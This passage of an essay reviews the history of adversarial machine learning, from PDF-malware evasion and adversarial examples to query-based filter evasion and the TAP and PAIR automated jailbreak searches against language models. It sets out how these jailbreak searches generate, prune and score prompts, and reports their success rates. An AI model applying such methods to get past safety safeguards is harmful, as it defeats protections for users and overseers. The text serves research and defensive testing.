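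I think this is the paper's most far-sighted result. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes the same problem in later defences and calls it gradient masking, where the defence hides a useful gradient from the attacker without making the decision boundary any safer. NIST lists an attack that broke several such defences, and Biggio and Roli point to another such defence, distillation, that failed against attacks that used surrogate models. Nobody had designed the 2013 networks to hide anything, but a tester who ran only the plain attack would have drawn the wrong conclusion about them.

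The authors suggested fitting the boundary more tightly around legitimate files or adding attack samples to the training set. They warned that better security would probably mean flagging more harmless files.

### The smallest change

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reached adversarial examples by a different route. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong, often by a change people barely notice. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group wanted to understand what deep networks (neural networks with many layers) had learned from images. They searched for the smallest change that would alter a network's answer:

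$$\min_{x'}\; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

where $f$ gives the network's label. They expected the method to alter the background or the shape of the object. Instead, the changes were almost invisible.

In the PDF example, this search would stop at five added keywords and a score of −0.1, while the Biggio attack would use all ten and reach −2.6. Finding the smallest change is a better way to measure a model's sensitivity, but finding the lowest score within a budget is a better security test, because an attacker has little reason to use less than the full budget. As evidence, Biggio and Roli cite later work by Carlini and David Wagner that used high-confidence examples to break defences that had resisted minimal ones.

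Many later papers nevertheless treated small changes as the whole security problem. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) called most of these defence papers "toy games" unrelated to any specific threat. In one counterexample, a pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers want the match and don't mind how it looks. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, had coined the term "adversarial example" while helping to write Szegedy's paper. He now prefers a definition that covers any input designed to cause a mistake, however large the change.

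This criticism mostly does not apply to the PDF experiment. It also has a distance limit, but the limit represents the attacker's effort, and the ban on removing keywords comes from how PDFs work.

### Who was first?

Biggio's group published at the Prague conference on 23–27 September 2013, about three months before Szegedy's paper went online in December. Szegedy may well have made the discovery first, however. Goodfellow says his earliest written record of Szegedy's work is an e-mail from 2012. Biggio and Roli say their idea came from reading the PDF detector paper, which appeared in 2013, though they could have seen a draft earlier.

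The timeline in *Wild Patterns* uses the dates of peer-reviewed publication, which places Szegedy's paper in 2014 and makes the gap look larger. Biggio and Roli were judging their own work, but they acknowledged the other side's case. They call the two discoveries parallel, cite a talk by Goodfellow in support, and thank him for feedback on the timeline.

Their larger complaint is that people date the field from 2014. They argue that adversarial machine learning was well established by then, that both groups found the same phenomenon in 2013, and that deep-learning researchers later rediscovered things security researchers already knew.

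Biggio and Roli's claim about the start date is correct. The spam papers of 2004 and 2005, the Berkeley classification of 2006, a 2007 workshop at a major machine-learning conference, and the AISec workshops all support it. Biggio and Roli put Dalvi's group first and Lowd and Meek second, and credit Berkeley with a broader view that included attacks on training. NIST traces the field back to Kearns and Li in 1988, although their result concerns corrupted training data rather than evasion.

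It is less clear that many people thought the field began in 2014. Biggio and Roli cite eleven papers that "implicitly" accept that date, but researchers can concentrate on deep networks without having a view about when the field began. Before *Wild Patterns* appeared, Goodfellow (2016) gave students a timeline that started with Dalvi in 2004 and listed Biggio's paper before Szegedy's.

### One method, two findings

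Both groups used gradients to find inputs that a model gets wrong, and NIST says they "independently discovered" an effective method. In that sense they found the same thing. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Szegedy and a third author, also supports this by pointing out that linear classifiers share the weakness people had blamed on deep networks.

But the 2013 paper's method is separate from the finding that a network with excellent results on ordinary photographs could fail because of changes nobody could see. The paper contains nothing like that finding, since its altered digits are visibly altered and its networks are small. The finding was very surprising, whereas it was not very surprising that a malicious file could pass a keyword counter by adding keywords common in harmless files.

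*Wild Patterns* also overstates the digit experiment by saying that the 2013 paper reported the first adversarial examples on handwritten digits against nonlinear algorithms. In that paper, the digit classifier was a linear SVM, and nonlinear classifiers appear only in the PDF tests.

### Surrogates, transfer and iterative attacks

The case for surrogates is strong. The 2013 paper describes training a surrogate on the target's own answers, and Nicolas Papernot and others later did this with deep networks. Biggio and colleagues also suggested training several surrogates and averaging them. Goodfellow's 2018 lecture reports a later experiment with a similar idea, in which adversarial images made using four deep networks at once reduced a fifth network's accuracy to between 0% and 6%.

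The two histories conflict on who first observed transfer. Goodfellow credits Szegedy's group. Biggio and Roli say the 2013 paper contained the first such experiment, "at least in a gray-box setting", meaning that the surrogate and target used the same algorithm on different data. This narrower claim is right about the dates. Elsewhere they say the paper was the first to show transfer between learning algorithms, but its experiments don't support that, because each surrogate was of the same type as its target.

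Szegedy's group found that their adversarial examples often fooled networks with different architectures or training data, even though nobody had built one network to imitate the other. This discovery was more general than the transfer attack Biggio's group had published earlier, so both sides can be right about who came first, depending on what "transfer" means.

At each iteration, the 2013 algorithm takes a gradient step and returns to the permitted region if it has gone too far. This is essentially the projected gradient attack that Aleksander Madry and others made a standard test for deep networks. But the general technique was already familiar in optimisation, so two groups who wanted to lower a score within a limit could easily have chosen it independently. The 2013 paper presents gradient descent as one of many well-known options and says that earlier work by Polina Golland inspired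 its approach.

Biggio and Roli call the later attacks independent rediscoveries. If they are right, the 2013 paper anticipated those attacks without influencing them. Their argument for more credit also implies that few deep-learning researchers had read the older work.

Gilmer and colleagues agree that research on defending against small changes mostly developed without close connections to earlier security research. Their own paper is an exception, and a good example of influence judged by citation and reuse. They describe their scheme as an extension of the "exploratory attack" framework from Berkeley, and credit Barreno and colleagues with the distinction between targeted and indiscriminate spammers.

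More recent papers usually cite the two groups together. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which Carlini co-wrote, cites both for adversarial examples without discussing who came first. *Position* (2025), by Rando, Zhang and colleagues, begins with attacks on spam filters in 2004 and then lists Biggio's and Szegedy's papers as attacks on images in deep-learning models. The list wrongly credits Biggio's 2013 paper with attacking deep-learning models, but it avoids the neglect that Biggio and Roli complained about.

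### Adversarial examples in 2025 and 2026

The original problem is still open. In the usual version for images, an attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, about 3% of the brightness range. In a 2026 conference paper, Rando and colleagues describe resistance to such small changes as "largely unsolved to this day". They blame slow progress partly on weak testing, since researchers have repeatedly announced defences that stronger attacks then broke.

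NIST names three kinds of defence that have held up better. Adversarial training adds correctly labelled attack examples to the training data, much as the 2013 paper suggested and Dalvi's group had done in 2004. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer, which can guarantee that small enough changes to the input won't alter the result. Formal verification proves a similar guarantee mathematically, but is hard to apply to large networks.

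The first two usually make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. In 2018, Goodfellow calculated that one defended image classifier was a better choice than the undefended model only if attackers supplied more than about 7.1% of the inputs. That would be a very large share for many systems, so an owner could reasonably decide against the defence.

Real attackers often don't use gradients. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, made with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. In a separate case, a person used wigs to get fake driving licences past a face-recognition service as part of a $2.5 million benefits fraud. But the surrogate attack does work outside the laboratory.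 Researchers trained a copy of Proofpoint's commercial email-protection system and used what they learned from it to evade the real one.

Language models have changed the problem again. Text consists of separate units, so an attacker can't alter a word slightly, and Rando and colleagues say that this makes gradient methods much less effective. When a language model also accepts images, attackers regain the kind of input on which gradient attacks work best, because they can change pixels by tiny amounts.

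Attackers may also have more freedom against language models that accept images than against image classifiers. A doctored photograph of a stop sign must still look like a stop sign for the classifier's answer to count as a mistake, but someone who wants a language model to write something harmful can submit any image, including one that looks like static. A limit on visible change makes sense only if the image must first get past a person, as it might on a web page that an AI agent visits. NIST cites mixed evidence on how well these models resist attack. In several papers, combining images with text gave some protection, while in others attackers defeated it by altering both at once.

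## Search by queries, automated jailbreaking and red-teaming

An attacker who follows a gradient needs either the classifier's formula or a surrogate for it. A spammer with a free account on a public email service starts with neither, but can send test messages to that account and learn whether the filter lets each one through. In *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) worked out how many tests the spammer needs to find the passing message closest to the one they wanted to send. Their longer treatment, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), appeared in a journal in 2012.

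### The cheapest message that passes

The attacker starts from the message they would most like to send, $x^A$, which the filter blocks. Changing it has a cost:

$$A(x) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} c_d\,|x_d - x_d^A|$$

Here $D$ is the number of features, such as counts of different words, and $c_d$ is the weight given to changing feature $d$ by one unit. A spammer loses little by swapping adjectives, but removing the link to the shop would defeat the purpose, so the link gets a high weight. The attacker wants a message that passes the filter with a weighted total of changes at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the minimum needed to pass.

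Suppose first that the attacker changes only one feature. The filter blocks the original message and passes a version altered by 16 units, so the threshold lies between 0 and 16. The attacker tests the midpoint, 8 units, and the filter blocks the message. Testing the midpoint of the remaining interval each time, the attacker finds that the filter passes 12, passes 10 and blocks 9, so the threshold must lie between 9 and 10. Each query halves the interval, so four queries narrow it from 16 units to 1, and ten would narrow an interval of 1,024 units to 1.

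### One point instead of the whole boundary

Real filters have many features, and the attacker doesn't know which one to change. Nelson and colleagues solved this for convex-inducing classifiers, which split all possible inputs into two sets, one of them convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, which is true of a disc but not a crescent. Linear filters are convex-inducing, and so is the sphere detector from the 2006 paper, because the region it treats as normal is a ball.

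When the blocked set is convex, the attacker never needs to combine changes, because if any message of a given cost passes, so does one that changes a single feature at the same cost. The inputs that cost at most $C$ form a diamond around $x^A$ with $2D$ corners, and each corner raises or lowers a single feature. The attacker tests the corners. If the filter blocks them all, it must also block everything inside the diamond, because every point inside is a weighted average of the corners. The attacker then knows that $C$ is too low. If any corner passes, the attacker has a working message and can try a lower cost.

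If the halving takes $L$ steps, this plain search needs at most $2DL$ queries. A better version searches one direction for about $\sqrt{L}$ steps before it checks the others, which brings the number down to

$$O\big(L + \sqrt{L}\,D\big)$$

where the $O$ hides a constant factor. Suppose a filter has 1,000 features, the minimum cost is somewhere between 1 and 16 units, and the attacker wants to come within 1% of it. The search halves the range on a logarithmic scale and needs nine steps. The plain version then takes at most 18,000 queries and the better one at most 14,009. Nelson and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee success in this case with fewer than 1,000.

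Lowd and Meek's earlier method first estimated the filter's entire boundary, which is manageable when the boundary is flat. For convex sets in general, the number of queries needed to estimate the boundary grows exponentially with the number of features. The 2010 search avoids this problem by leaving most of the boundary unknown. Many different filters would have given the same answers to the attacker's queries, and the attacker only needs one message that, for each of these filters, gets through with close to the smallest change possible.

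### When the search becomes expensive

"Efficient" in these papers means the number of queries grows polynomially with the number of features, so it can still be large. If the passing set is the convex one, as with the sphere detector, testing corners doesn't work, because the passing input closest to the one the attacker wants to send may lie in the middle of a face. Nelson and colleagues adapted an existing algorithm based on random walks, whose query count grows roughly as $D^5$. With 100 features, that is around ten billion queries, enough that a mail provider would probably detect the attack.

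The result that favors the attacker depends even more on how the size of a change is measured. Suppose the blocked set is convex, but the attacker measures straight-line distance instead of adding up the separate changes. In the worst case, finding an unblocked input at most twice the minimum distance away then takes at least 1.3 million queries with 100 features, and about $10^{62}$ with 1,000.

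The papers contain proofs rather than attacks on working filters, and their attacker has several advantages over a real one. It can test any combination of feature values, while a spammer has to write an email that produces them. The filter doesn't retrain during the search or give noisy answers, and the attacker makes no effort to look innocent. Nelson and colleagues said their algorithms were more useful to analysts studying a filter's weaknesses than to attackers, which seems right given these obstacles.

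### Tree of Attacks with Pruning

Thirteen years later, Nelson returned to attacks that use only a system's replies. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) presented an automatic search for jailbreaks called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). Nelson was the fourth of the paper's seven authors, and Hyrum Anderson, also at Robust Intelligence, was the fifth.

One language model generates several versions of a prompt, and a second discards those that stray from the original request. The target model responds to the rest. The second model scores the responses, and the search continues from the prompts whose responses scored highest.

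The main test used 50 harmful requests. TAP found a jailbreak of GPT-4 for 90% of them, using an average of 28.8 queries per request. The best earlier method that worked from replies alone succeeded for 60%, with an average of 39.6 queries. (The paper's introduction gives 37.7, but the results table lists that number for GPT-3.5.) TAP succeeded for only 4% of requests on Llama-2-7B, a small open model. All these models are now old, so the percentages don't describe current systems.

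Mehrotra and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed, using GPT-4 Turbo as the target. The full version succeeded on 84% of requests with an average of 22.5 queries. When the first model proposed only one version at a time, success fell to 48%, even though the researchers repeated the search until it used more queries in total. When they kept the first model's multiple versions but didn't remove off-topic prompts, success was 72% and the average rose to 55.4 queries. They suggest this drop occurred because the search keeps only the ten highest-scoring prompts, so off-topic ones can take the place of useful ones.

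### Distance and judges

In both the 2010 search and TAP, the attacker succeeds without reconstructing the target. Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that keeping a model's details secret does not prevent attacks, and the 2010 papers had already proved something similar for a family of simple classifiers.

The mathematics doesn't carry over, though. There is no agreed measure of how far one prompt is from another, so "the closest jailbreak to a given prompt" has no clear meaning, and there is no reason to expect the prompts that a model refuses to form a convex set. TAP's check for off-topic prompts is the nearest equivalent to a distance measure. It rules out changes that would make success worthless, much as a spammer might give the link to the shop infinite weight in the 2010 formula so that it is never removed. But the check doesn't rank the prompts that pass it.

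TAP therefore has no guarantee like the 2010 bound, and 28.8 queries is only an average from an experiment. That average is far below the thousands of queries in the spam example partly because the attacking model has already learned a lot about language and persuasion, while the 2010 attacker knows only the filter's general type. The target's replies also contain more information than a yes or no.

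A spam filter's verdict shows immediately whether an attack worked. With a language model, a person or another model has to read the answer and decide whether it contains what the attacker asked for. TAP builds on PAIR, which Chao, Robey and colleagues introduced two months earlier in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023). They asked three experts to label 100 pairs of prompts and answers, and compared six automatic judges with the experts' majority view. GPT-4 matched the majority 88% of the time. For their experiments they used Llama Guard instead, which raised fewer false alarms but missed 47% of the jailbreaks.

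The choice of requests and judge can greatly change the results. Mehrotra and colleagues report that GCG, an attack that uses the model's own weights, had a 54% success rate on Llama-2, a figure they say they took from the PAIR paper. The July 2024 version of the PAIR paper reports 2%, with different requests and a different judge. Comparing results across papers is therefore nearly meaningless unless the papers use the same requests and judge.

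The problem remains in 2026. Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh (2026) still use PAIR and TAP as baselines in *TRAP*. On six of the seven models they tested, their method succeeded on 45.6% to 97.9% of requests, with at most ten attempts per request. They count an answer as a jailbreak if it scores at least 7 out of 10, whereas the judges that came with PAIR and TAP require a full 10. To their credit, they also compared nine automatic judging procedures and checked them against human labels.

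### What the jailbreak papers cite

Neither the TAP paper nor the PAIR paper cites Nelson's early work, or anything by Biggio or by Lowd and Meek. This is fairly strong evidence that the early papers did not directly influence either one through their text, especially TAP, since Nelson co-wrote it and could have suggested a citation. Chao and colleagues say that PAIR was inspired by social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up secrets. Both papers do cite Szegedy's and Goodfellow's work on adversarial examples, which places them in the deep-learning tradition. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also includes PAIR and describes it as "a general red teaming template".

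The TAP paper cites a 2018 attack on text classifiers that Lowd co-wrote, and the PAIR paper cites a 2017 query attack from the AISec workshop, which Nelson had twice co-chaired. These citations are weak links to the older field, showing only that the two communities overlapped. Nelson himself and the problem he worked on connect the 2010 search to TAP.

### Three testing habits from security

The early security papers also recommended ways of testing, and these transfer to language models better than the algorithms do.

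Barreno and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. By the same reasoning, a defence should be tested against an attacker who knows it is there. When Chao and colleagues tried PAIR against two defences, they instead found jailbreaks on undefended models and then tried the same prompts on defended ones. Success on GPT-4 fell from 48% to 25% with the stronger defence, but an attacker who could adapt to it might do better, so 25% is probably too low. Mehrotra and colleagues used a stricter test, running TAP directly against models with a filter on their answers. The success rate on GPT-4 was 84%, close to the 90% without the filter.

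The second habit is to attack a system before anyone depends on it. In the 2013 evasion paper, Biggio and colleagues simulated attacks so designers could compare classifiers before choosing one.

They also measured how often the system failed as the attack grew stronger. They plotted this as a security evaluation curve, with attack strength on the horizontal axis and the share of attacks caught on the vertical axis. Suppose detector A catches 99% of unmodified malicious files and detector B catches 96%. If the attacker adds ten keywords to each file, A catches 5% and B catches 60%. B is the better choice against attackers who adapt, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

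For jailbreaks, the obvious measure of strength is the number of attempts. If a model refuses 99% of attempts at a request, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times still has a 63% chance of getting an answer. A success rate at one number of attempts, such as Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh's ten, is a single point on the curve of success rate against attempts. Chao and colleagues plotted a version of this curve for PAIR and found that most jailbreaks came in the first or second round. Conversations of more than 50 rounds did worse because the attacking model kept repeating itself. More effort doesn't necessarily make an attack stronger, so these curves are harder to interpret than the ones for PDF files.

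### Where red-teaming came from

Red-teaming means attacking one's own system, or a client's, to find its weaknesses before others do. The name comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy, and computer security borrowed it long before language models. In the Berkman Klein Center's *An Inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* (2025), Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft's AI Red Team says that AI red-teaming and traditional cybersecurity share "a continuous game of cat and mouse". Microsoft also discussed the lessons of cybersecurity for AI testing in a podcast with Ciaran Martin, the founder of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

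Red-teaming also drew on research on offensive and harmful text and on specialists outside computer science, neither of which required the Berkeley taxonomy. The PAIR paper cites a 2019 study by Emily Dinan and others, who had people try to break a system for detecting offensive messages and then used the results to improve it. It also cites two papers from 2022, one by Deep Ganguli and others on people attacking language models by hand, and one by Ethan Perez and others on using language models to attack each other. Perez's group had the central idea of automated red-teaming before PAIR or TAP. Mehrotra and colleagues note that OpenAI employed experts from a variety of fields to write prompts that exposed GPT-4's failures.

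Anderson is a more direct connection between adversarial machine learning and corporate red-teaming, although accounts of his role differ. According to his Cisco author page, *Hyrum Anderson*, he founded Microsoft's AI Red Team and chaired its governing board. The CyberWire's podcast *Afternoon Cyber Tea with Ann Johnson 10.3.23* (2023), which had Anderson and Siva Kumar as guests, introduces Siva Kumar as the founder. Splunk describes Anderson as "a founding member", which is compatible with both accounts. Foresight Institute's *Hyrum Anderson* adds that he oversaw the team's first exercises on AI systems already in use.

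Anderson worked with Nelson at Robust Intelligence after leaving Microsoft, so that work cannot have shaped the team's founding. He could still have known the Berkeley papers by then, as many people in the field did.

### Testing again after fine-tuning

Nelson's May 2024 post on fine-tuning is now on Cisco's website, but Robust Intelligence (2024) announced the findings on 28 May, and Cisco bought the company only in August, according to Harvard Magazine's *Understanding AI Vulnerabilities*. Fine-tuned variants of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers much more often than the original model. Nelson's team had chosen Llama-2-7B because it held up well in their earlier work on automatic jailbreaking, which is consistent with TAP's 4% success rate against it.

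Besides harmfulness, they scored whether the model understood each prompt and whether it complied, on the same scale from 0 to 4. These scores matter because a model can give a harmless answer simply because it misunderstood the prompt. Understanding hardly differed, at 3.93 for the original and about 3.8 for the variants, but compliance rose from 0.54 to about 1.7. The variants therefore complied much more with jailbreak instructions without understanding them any better. The evidence covers one small model and three variants that the same researchers had trained in similar ways, so the exact numbers may not generalise.

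Nelson admits in the Cisco post that nobody fully understands the cause. He points out that people can take a history class without getting worse at mathematics, but fine-tuning a model on one subject can damage what it learned earlier. He recommends testing models during and after development and adding a separate safety layer that fine-tuning can't affect. The post advertises a Cisco product for doing this, but the advice is reasonable without it.

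It also resembles his 2008 defence for spam filters, which tested each email before the filter learned from it. The 2024 advice applies the test to the finished model instead of the training data.

Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) described this risk in January, before Nelson warned of it. Microsoft (2026) still advised teams to run safety evaluations alongside capability tests whenever they adapt a model, because a small amount of new data can change its safety behaviour without making it less useful.
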